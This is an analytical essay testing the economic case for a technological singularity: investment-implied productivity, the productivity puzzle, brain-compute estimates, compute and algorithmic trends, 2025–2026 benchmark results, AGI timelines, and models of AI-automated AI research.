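A rise in information equipment's share of business equipment has been a false alarm once before. The share has only recently returned to the level it reached in the early 2000s, after the internet boom. It fell after that earlier rise, and growth did not take off.

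### From spending to expected productivity

High investment can nevertheless be informative, because companies that build now must expect to earn the money back. Wachter and Wachter use this to work out what the companies would have to believe. In their model, output in the AI sector is

Y = z^(1−α)K^α

where K is capital, z is productivity and α is capital's share of the sector's income. Firms add capital until the next unit is expected to earn just enough to cover its financing and depreciation. Solving for that point shows that the amount of capital they want is proportional to z. If z suddenly becomes 2.7 times as large, they want 2.7 times as much capital, and investment surges while they build it.

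Wachter and Wachter calculated that productivity would have to jump by a factor of roughly 2.7 to justify the spending expected in 2027. Annual spending rises by much more than that, about sevenfold from 2022 to 2027, because companies are adding new capital as well as replacing old equipment. Suppose 15% of the capital wears out each year and the 2022 spending was just enough to replace it. The spending in their figures then leaves the companies with about 2.6 times as much capital by the end of 2027. If 25% wears out each year, the factor is 3.5. The inferred jump in productivity thus depends a lot on how long the equipment lasts.

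Firms may also invest because of a jump that has not happened yet. In the same model, a probability p that productivity will rise by a factor of 2.7 next year multiplies the capital firms want by

[(1 − p) + p × 2.7^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

If we assume α is one third, a 50% chance makes this factor about 1.8, so firms would want nearly 80% more capital even though current productivity had not changed. An economist can't tell from the size of a building programme alone how much of it reflects better technology today and how much reflects hope of future improvement.

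The result rests on several assumptions:

- The last dollar invested is expected to break even. Wachter and Wachter call this conservative, since companies would normally want to do better.
- Companies maximise their value and judge their prospects sensibly. The method has no way to detect shared overoptimism.
- Investors around the world supply as much money as the companies want at a fixed rate of return.
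- The companies really will spend about $1.09 trillion in 2027. This is the researchers' own estimate, built up from disclosed contracts and plans, because no company has issued formal guidance for that year.

The second assumption seems the most doubtful. Anyone reasoning this way in the late 1990s would have forecast high profits from the spending on fibre-optic cable, but several of the companies that laid it went bankrupt within a few years. Companies may also invest heavily to take business from rivals, which can be rational for them even if the economy as a whole gains little.

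Wachter and Wachter estimate that this one jump would add about 5 percentage points to US output by 2030. Their more extreme scenarios add further jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance in each of two years, bringing the total addition by 2030 to as much as 58 points. They chose the 50% to represent maximum uncertainty and to produce scenarios as varied as the industry's own forecasts, not because the spending data imply it.

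Even that may not meet Nordhaus's definition of an economic singularity. If output grew by 58 percentage points over four years on top of ordinary growth of 2% a year, growth would average about 13.5% a year, though it could still pass 20% in a single year.

At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, based on which tasks it can do. Wachter and Wachter infer their much higher figures from the investment in AI. The gap could mean that economists underestimate AI or that companies are overbuilding, and the spending figures are compatible with both.

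Wachter and Wachter's model also casts doubt on interest rates as a warning sign. The Stanford researchers expect rates to rise if people anticipate explosive growth, because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. But in the model the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because an uncertain boom also makes people want safe assets. Government borrowing could easily raise the rate by that much.

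### The productivity puzzle

Heavy investment without a visible gain in productivity is an old problem. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown by about 1.5% a year since 1973, roughly half its earlier pace, although businesses had been buying computers for decades.

Growth then revived to almost 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. Much of the revival came from the computer industry and from industries that used computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale trade. Growth then fell back to about 1.5% a year until 2019. Part of this slowdown appears in Nordhaus's industry figures, where multifactor productivity growth in computer and electronics manufacturing fell from 11.0% a year between 1987 and 2000 to 4.5% a year between 2000 and 2014.

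Kurzweil expected computing to accelerate the whole economy, but according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited*, growth stayed close to trend. This century, US output grew by more than 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of a housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil called the missing gains a "productivity puzzle".

The most common defence is that a new technology takes a long time to raise productivity. American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but at first many owners replaced only the steam engine and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt factories so that each machine had its own motor. Firms that adopt AI may likewise have to reorganise first. While they do, measured productivity can look worse, because staff spend paid hours redesigning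 work, and statisticians mostly don't count the new way of working as output.

This defence is plausible, and it explains why productivity data showing no effect so soon after generative AI arrived are weak evidence that AI won't matter. But the precedents don't support a singularity either. The computer revival raised annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for nine years. A repeat would make Americans roughly 14% richer than they would otherwise have been. That is a large gain, but growth would return to normal once firms had finished adjusting.

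The data for 2025 and 2026 have not resolved Solow's puzzle. The Stanford researchers see no break in the growth of labour productivity or total factor productivity, and most executives in the four-country survey mentioned earlier saw no effect from AI at their firms. AI has, however, clearly shown up in the investment statistics.

### Do statistics miss free digital goods?

Statisticians value a product at its price, so a free map or video call adds nothing directly to output. Hal Varian, then chief economist at Google, argued that productivity was growing fast in Silicon Valley and that economists had no good way to measure it. If he was right, Nordhaus's negative results could be due to measurement error.

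Nordhaus first replied that businesses buy most information technology (77% of it in 2002). If free online services help an airline fill its planes, the airline carries more passengers with the same staff and aircraft, and the gain appears in its productivity. That leaves possible unmeasured gains in consumer purchases, which made up about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus supposed that statisticians underestimate productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, which he considered the most anyone could claim. He calculated that correcting this would raise overall growth by 0.025 points, but the correct figure is ten times that, 0.25 points (10% of 2.5%).

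In 2015 he also estimated the value of free services from the time people spend on them. He assumed that 245 million adults spend an hour and a half a day online, a third of it for personal purposes, and that each personal hour is worth $9 more than whatever it replaced. He arrived at $135 billion a year, or 0.7% of GDP. But his inputs give about $400 billion, or 2.2%, and he seems to have multiplied by one-third twice. If the value grew from nothing in 1995, leaving it out of GDP lowered measured growth by about 0.11 percentage points a year, compared with the 0.04 he reported.

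With both corrections, the missing growth comes to as much as 0.36 percentage points a year. This would explain around a quarter of the slowdown after 2004, more than Nordhaus allowed but far too little to hide an economic singularity. Measurement errors can explain a slowdown only if they have grown, and earlier statisticians also missed a great deal, including much of the value of antibiotics and indoor plumbing.

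Later estimates are similar in size. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, and several colleagues asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. They calculated that counting Facebook's value would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth. Counting many free services together would add more, though people who use one to replace another don't gain the full value of both. The lab plans to include such estimates in its tracker.

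The 2017 revision contains a better test that doesn't require pricing free services. If statisticians underestimated how fast computers and software were improving, industries that use them, such as airlines, steel mills and farms, would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs, and their measured productivity growth would accelerate. Nordhaus looked at industries with reliable data from 1987 to 2014 and found no general acceleration. Productivity growth rose from 2.1% to 3.2% a year in air transport but fell from 2.1% to 0.6% in rail. The test can't detect gains that go directly to consumers, and it doesn't cover the years of generative AI.

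### Would a threshold show up in advance?

Another objection is that the tests are designed to detect a gradual approach, whereas a singularity might begin when machines cross a threshold. In Hanson's model from the first section, growth takes off only once machines that can replace workers become cheap enough, and wages and capital's share of income may show no sign of this beforehand. If productivity would look ordinary until the threshold, then ordinary productivity is as likely with a singularity ten years away as with none, and it should not change anyone's estimate of whether one is coming.

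In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one commenter thought that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about how technological change would look. The commenter still took the results as evidence against an early singularity. On economic grounds alone, the commenter put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but kept a meaningful probability that it would come soon.

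Nordhaus expected that any singularity would "flash warning signals" early enough for people to prepare. The signals do appear early in his simulation, but only because he assumed that machines improve steadily and replace labour gradually. In a model where how well machines replace people changes suddenly, the signals might not appear decades ahead.

The first of two better replies to the objection is that people who see a threshold coming will act on it by building data centres, bidding up technology shares and saving less. The Stanford interest-rate indicator and Wachter and Wachter's method are both meant to detect such expectations, so they can give a warning before productivity changes. However, they measure what investors believe, and investors can be wrong in either direction.

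Second, crossing the threshold would not transform the economy immediately. Companies would still have to build robots, factories and power stations, and their orders would appear in the statistics. If growth jumped from 2% to 20% a year, average growth over the previous 12 months would reach 6.5% three months after the jump and 11% after six. These figures would help confirm the change, but they might come too late for anyone who wanted to prepare.

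The tests therefore give good evidence against one version of the argument, in which digital technology had already put the American economy well along a smooth path to explosive growth by about 2014. The Stanford readings make it very unlikely that such growth had begun by the middle of 2026. But they can't rule out a threshold in the next few years. An argument that relies on such a threshold can't use steady economic trends as support either, and depends on whether machines will soon be able to do what people do. Data on the machines themselves are more likely to show this than national accounts are.

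## Does cheaper computing produce machine intelligence?

Step 5 of the argument is that cheap computing yields machine intelligence. People have traditionally supported this step with the comparison Kurzweil used. They extend the price curve for computing until a reasonable budget buys as many calculations per second as a brain performs.

### Estimating the brain

Nobody can directly measure how many calculations a brain performs per second, so researchers estimate the number, and their estimates differ enormously. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil assumed 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He later used 10^16.

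In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second.

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail the simulation has to include. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated 10^18 calculations per second for a model of when each neuron fires, 10^22 for the electrical behaviour inside each cell, and 10^25 if the cell's chemistry matters as well. Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods of estimating the requirement in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He thought that 10^15 calculations per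 second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that a machine was unlikely to need more than 10^21.

Gaps like these move the date by less than one might expect, as Kurzweil argued about his own estimate. If computing per dollar doubles every T years, multiplying the computing needed to match a brain by R delays the date by T × log₂R years. The table uses doubling times of one year, which Kurzweil reported in 2001; 16 months, from his later figures; and 21 months, which matches the recent pace for AI chips.

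| Brain needs more computing by a factor of | Delay if computing doubles every 12 months | Every 16 months | Every 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 years | 8.9 years | 11.6 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 13.3 years | 17.4 years |
| 10,000 | 13.3 years | 17.7 years | 23.3 years |
| 10 billion | 33 years | 44 years | 58 years |

A thousandfold error would move a date of 2029 to between 2039 and 2046. That is a big change for a forecaster, but not for someone who only wants to know whether machines will catch up this century. The last row shows the gap between Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 and the 10^25 needed for a simulation that includes cell chemistry.

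The assumed budget matters as much as the estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil asked when $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing. A buyer with $1 billion could get the same amount 20 doublings earlier, or about 27 years at 16 months per doubling. By 2015, the government-funded supercomputer Tianhe-2 was running at about three times Kurzweil's figure for a brain. It showed no sign of human-level intelligence, because nobody knew what program would produce it.

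In a reply to a critic, published in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil called hardware a necessary but not sufficient condition for machine intelligence. He said the way to learn how to write the software was to study the human brain.

Comparing speeds also leaves out learning. A brain that performs 10^16 calculations per second performs about 10^25 in 30 years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 calculations to train, about 50 times as many. That ratio is a poor guide to how Grok 4 compares with a 30-year-old, because the person started with a brain that evolution had already shaped and learned from far less text.

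### The dispute over software

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 essay for MIT Technology Review, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the software half of step 5. They argued that running existing programs faster would not produce a singularity. In a passage reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they wrote that the necessary software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", and that scientists had only begun to develop that understanding.

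AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, sets out their reasoning in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015). Engineers could get the software in three ways, and Allen and Greaves thought each unlikely to succeed by 2045:

- **Understanding the brain in detail.** Allen and Greaves thought neuroscience advanced irregularly, through unpredictable insights and slow laboratory work. They also described a "complexity brake". The more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so each further step takes more specialised knowledge. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quoted them as saying that the brain's structure was getting harder to understand as people learned more.
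- **Copying a brain.** A scan shows how the parts connect but not what they do. Allen and Greaves compared this to bird flight, in an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* picked up: a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how the bird flies.
- **Building something equivalent from scratch.** AI programs of the time worked in narrow fields and failed outside them. Allen and Greaves's example of what such programs lacked was the ability to infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance.

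Kurzweil answered within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, which he had written partly to answer the objection that software was not improving while hardware advanced rapidly. He repeated his comparison of technology to a gas and his claim that new paradigms replace exhausted ones. His new arguments were about the brain.

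Kurzweil's main argument was that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves implied, because it has to fit in the genome. He put the design information at tens of millions of bytes and the connections in an adult brain at about 100 trillion. If the design takes 25 million bytes, or 200 million bits, the genome has one bit for every 500,000 connections, too few to specify each one. Much of the wiring must therefore repeat the same patterns, and experience must supply the rest, as it can for an AI system.

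This is a good argument against the idea that engineers would have to work out every circuit separately. It is a much weaker argument for expecting quick understanding, because a short description can be very hard to interpret. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can tell the best move just by reading them. Kurzweil also explained that he had proposed that researchers work out what each kind of neuron and each module does and then use those methods in AI, not that they simulate a whole brain blindly from the bottom up.

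Neither side had good grounds for its date. Kurzweil expected people to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, the biologist PZ Myers (2010) objected that Kurzweil had no reason to name a date beyond a vague appeal to exponential growth. AI Impacts made a similar criticism of Allen and Greaves. Even if progress is slow and has a long way to go, one needs some measure of both the speed and the distance to conclude that the singularity won't arrive by 2045.

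### Who was right?

Allen and Greaves were more accurate about brain science. In a 2005 interview excerpted by Econlib (2005), Kurzweil called it conservative to expect effective models of the brain by the mid-2020s, but researchers did not get close. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is not a model of what the brain does.

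Allen and Greaves were wrong that AI could not advance much until scientists had explained human cognition. In 2012, a year after their essay, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two graphics cards made for video games to train a neural network to recognise images. A neural network is a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers to improve its answers. Theirs had an error rate of 15.3% in the field's main contest, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Developers later built the language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals by training much larger networks to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Researchers still only partly understand how these models reach their answers.

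This history is the best evidence for step 5. The New Republic's *The Prophet* traces systems like ChatGPT to ideas from the 1950s and 1960s, so the basic approach existed for decades before people could afford to run it on a large scale. Kurzweil reports that computing per dollar has grown 11,200-fold since 2005. By that figure, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would have cost over $1 trillion at 2005 prices, and no company would have paid for it. Besides cheap computing, developers needed better training methods and the text and images that people had put on the internet.

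Kurzweil was right that systems that learn would avoid much of the complexity. But he was wrong to expect neuroscience to show how to build them, since it contributed only loose inspiration. He did acknowledge in 2011 that much of AI had progressed without insight into how the brain does similar things.

Both sides misjudged the tightrope example. Language models now handle such inferences easily. In 2011 a commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* suspected that by the time a program could do this, AI as capable as people would not be far off. Such AI may be close, but several years after the inference became routine, forecasters still disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

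Another version of the argument does not rely on the price curve. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) wrote that they did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that software keeps pace with hardware, or that progress is exponential. They thought several routes could lead to human-level AI, including better algorithms, larger datasets, advances in neuroscience and strong commercial incentives. If any one of these succeeded, an intelligence explosion could follow. They gave human-level AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2100. An end to cheaper chips would therefore delay the outcome they describe without refuting their argument. But a smooth fall in prices does not support their argument either, and the range of dates they allow is very wide.

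### What pays for the growth in computing

Developers have increased the total number of calculations used to train leading language models, known as training compute, about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In Epoch's data, performance per dollar of AI chips has grown much more slowly, by 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Together, these two increases would raise compute about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth.

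Because these factors multiply, their shares come from logarithms. Cheaper chips account for about 25% of the growth (ln 1.49 / ln 5), and higher spending accounts for the rest. These shares are approximate because the periods don't quite match.

The chip figure also holds over a longer period than the last three years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 for 5.5 times the price, adjusted for inflation, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. That gain also works out to 49% a year over nine years.

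An older analysis by Epoch AI divides the growth into a factor of 1.41 a year from faster chips, 1.69 from more chips and 1.53 from longer training runs. Faster chips again account for about a quarter of the total, but this measures speed per chip, and buyers also paid more for each chip. More chips and longer runs both cost money, so they count as spending.

If spending had stayed at its 2020 level, training compute would have grown only as fast as chips got cheaper. Spending that grows 3.5-fold a year rises about 1,800-fold in six years, and chips that improve by 49% a year take almost 19 years to produce the same increase. With flat spending, developers would therefore reach the training compute of 2026 in about 2045. Today's machines arrived early mainly because companies decided to spend vastly more, which a forecaster who only extended the price curve would have missed.

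The division understates the contribution of cheap chips in one respect. Kurzweil's second feedback loop is that falling prices attract money, and companies might never have raised their budgets if a dollar had bought no more computing than it did in 2020. The quarter is an accounting share and doesn't show what would have happened if chips had stagnated.

Spending can't grow at this pace for long. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. At that rate, annual spending of about $40 billion would pass $2.5 trillion after three years and $10 trillion after four, which is more than a third of US GDP in 2024. The next table shows how training compute changes if spending slows while chips keep improving by 49% a year.

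| Training spending each year | Growth in compute each year | Time for compute to grow tenfold | Compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 3.5-fold, as now | 5.2-fold | 1.4 years | about 3,900 times |
| Doubles | 3.0-fold | 2.1 years | 235 times |
| Rises 20% | 1.8-fold | 4.0 years | 18 times |
| Stays level | 1.5-fold | 5.8 years | 7 times |

Several limits could cause the slowdown. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their computing faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Once they use most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as chip production, and the computing power of all AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can't keep getting longer either. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI expects the longest runs to last a full year by around 2029 and thinks developers are unlikely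 to go beyond that. If longer runs had been contributing a factor of 1.4 to fivefold annual growth in training compute, that growth would drop to about 3.6-fold once runs stopped getting longer.

### Better methods

AI improves partly through more training compute and partly because developers learn to reach the same performance with less of it. Published estimates of this second kind of progress, called algorithmic progress, differ widely, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, compares three that roughly agree. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency improves fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated about threefold a year.

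Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They then looked only at open models, which many companies can host, to reduce the effect of changes in profit margins. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, the threefold yearly gain remained.

The most extreme estimates are much further apart. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a gain of only 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the least compute needed to reach an existing capability level falls about 60-fold a year. Catching up is easier than setting a record because a later developer can learn from what already works and train on text that a better model wrote. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can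 change estimates nearly tenfold, and that much of the gain may come from better data, so "algorithmic" may be the wrong word.

If better methods bring a threefold gain each year, training improves by a factor of about 15 a year (5 × 3), and cheaper chips directly account for about 15% of that on a logarithmic scale. If the gain from methods is 1.6-fold, the chips' share is 19%. With methods still improving threefold a year, a freeze in spending would slow progress less than the last table implies, because better methods and cheaper chips together would still give a 4.5-fold gain a year. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also require computing, so a tighter budget might reduce that gain too.

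Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimated how much computing adds to AI research over the long run. They model research output as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is the stock of computing, L the number of researchers and A their productivity. They set α at 0.20, because research organisations pay about 80% of the value they create to their staff. With the same number of researchers, doubling output then takes 2^5, or 32, times as much computing. If computing doubles every two years, that takes ten years, which is how long the numbers of AI papers and patents have taken to double.

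This looks like the slow progress Allen and Greaves expected, but papers are a poor measure of what machines can do. In the same study, scores on machine-learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk also assumed that AI uses a constant share of all computing, which they doubt themselves because Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Leading AI companies spend a far larger share of their budgets on computing than ordinary research organisations do, which suggests a higher α. If α were 0.5, doubling output would take only 4 times as much computing.

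### The record of 2025 and 2026

The broadest measure of the results is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since then. Models that don't reason this way improved by 6 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first at 166, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

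The index rises linearly while its inputs grow exponentially, much as in chess and weather forecasting. But as with chess ratings, the shape of the curve depends on the unit, and nobody knows how much useful work one point represents.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March, reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its chart can't show whether the trend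 has since sped up or slowed.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is also saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish the best models. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch AI, which runs the test, later corrected errors and cut the set to 43 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the test saturated. The two sets differ, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

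These results favour Kurzweil's side of the 2011 dispute. Systems that learn from data, on hardware that keeps getting cheaper, now do work that almost everyone in 2011 would have called intelligent, and the complexity brake has not stopped them. Anyone who still holds that machine intelligence must wait for a theory of cognition needs to explain what these systems are doing, if it is not intelligent.

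The scores don't measure how much of a person's job the machines can do. Benchmarks favour tasks with clear goals and answers that are quick to check. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and a worker who did so would need close supervision. Ability also varies by field. Astra leads in mathematics, but on software engineering it scores 164 on Epoch's version of the index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A mathematical proof is right or wrong whoever reads it, while a nurse or a manager has to deal with particular people and with facts that nobody has written down.

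### Is 2029 still a reasonable date?

Forecasters disagree partly about AI and partly about what they are forecasting. Kurzweil wrote in *So what is the singularity?* (2005) that machines would match "the range and subtlety of human intelligence" within a quarter century, but his test for 2029 is a conversation by text. The table compares his date with forecasts from mid-2026. The Metaculus dates come from a July 2026 copy of the site's question list. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published its survey in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions.

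| Forecaster | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test and two written tests, and learns a video game | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil | A machine passes a demanding Turing test | 2029 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, does well on exams and programming problems, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
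| FRI, superforecasters | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| FRI, experts | The same | 2050 |

The FRI dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100. The typical expert gave this an 80% chance, so the year by which experts think such AI is more likely than not to have arrived is somewhat later than 2050. FRI has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

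The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, starts with a narrower milestone, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimate that METR's horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the second half of 2028. At the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, it would reach that length in the spring of 2030. Both dates are close to Kurzweil's, but they extend the trend beyond the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable, and they count a task as done at a 50% success rate.

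Even the Turing test has easier and harder versions. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes an experiment in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, instructed to play a humanlike character. The judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor uses a harder version, in which three judges each interview every candidate for two hours. Kurzweil could win that bet in 2029 even if machines could not replace a good accountant or lawyer for another twenty years, so his date and the FRI experts' could both be right.

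## Can AI that helps to build AI supply the missing acceleration?

Cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better methods could keep improving AI at a steady pace without producing a singularity. Step 6 of the argument, that machine intelligence improves itself, is a reason for the pace to rise. If AI does part of the research that leads to better AI, each advance can bring the next one sooner.

Most people who now expect an intelligence explosion think it will come from AI that helps to build better AI. This requires automating only AI research, so the argument no longer depends on whether software has changed hospitals or schools. In autumn 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and several other researchers made this case in a joint paper. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*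 (2026), only a few thousand people develop the most advanced models today. A company can run many copies of an AI system at once, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. The group accepts that scarce hardware, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could still prevent an explosion.

### More researchers, harder problems

Diminishing returns alone don't settle the question, because the number of researchers grows too. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a simple model in which AI can already do every task in AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. The table extends two of Eth and Davidson's examples to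 a fourth doubling.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the fizzle, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last but has only twice as many researchers, so it takes 50% longer. In the explosion, each doubling needs only 50% more papers and has twice as many researchers, so it takes 25% less time. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, would take nearly 19 years in the first case and seven and a half months in the second. In the second case, the gain would become infinite after eight months.

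Outside this simple model, Eth and Davidson use a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software takes longer than the last if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and less than 8 days.

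Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1, because AI software seems to have improved faster than the number of researchers grew, though both rates are hard to measure. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), models two further unknowns: how much research speeds up when full automation arrives, and how far software is from its limits. The limits matter because even an r of 3 would have little effect if software could improve only fourfold.

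### How strong the loop has to be

Today's AI does only part of the research, so a test of the present loop has to allow for partial help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, provide one. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability, and let R be total research effort. A common way to write the growth rate of A is

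growth rate of A = cR^λ/A^β

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how quickly further gains become harder. Now suppose that every 1% rise in A leads to AI that adds e% to research effort. The top of the fraction then rises by λe% and the bottom by β%. Growth speeds up if λe is larger than β, or

L = (λ/β) × e > 1

L is the strength of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues split e into two parts, the capability gained from better methods and the research effort gained from more capability. They call growth that passes this test a self-sustaining acceleration, because it would continue even if the number of people and chips stayed fixed.

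To quantify the condition, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that methods and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, which makes λ/β equal to 1. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. Those 7 points would have to triple research effort, because the next threefold gain needs three times the effort to arrive in the same time. That is about 15% more effort per point, on a logarithmic scale.

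They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, nobody had clearly shown that AI helped engineers. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so L is about 0.56.

The next table shows what this implies if the first threefold gain in efficiency takes a year, the numbers of people and chips stay fixed, and the speed of research is proportional to effort.

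| Research effort after each threefold gain | First gain | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 1.9-fold (9% per point) | 12 months | 19 months | 31 months | 51 months |
| Triples (the threshold) | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Quadruples | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |

In the top row, AI nearly doubles the research effort each time, but progress still slows. In the bottom row, all later gains together take only three more years, so the model reaches infinity after four years in total.

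Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop seems to be getting stronger but isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. Their inputs are too uncertain to put much weight on the second point. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is one estimate they cite, λ/β is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7% per point, which the present loop would already meet. If methods improve only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold is 42%.

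The 9% could also be far too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and the staff who gave it were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. Research also requires computing for experiments, which faster programming doesn't supply. If salaries are about a third of the cost, as in another estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, and each input counts in proportion to its cost, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only about 1.6-fold. That reduces the 9% to 3% per point, and L to about 0.19.

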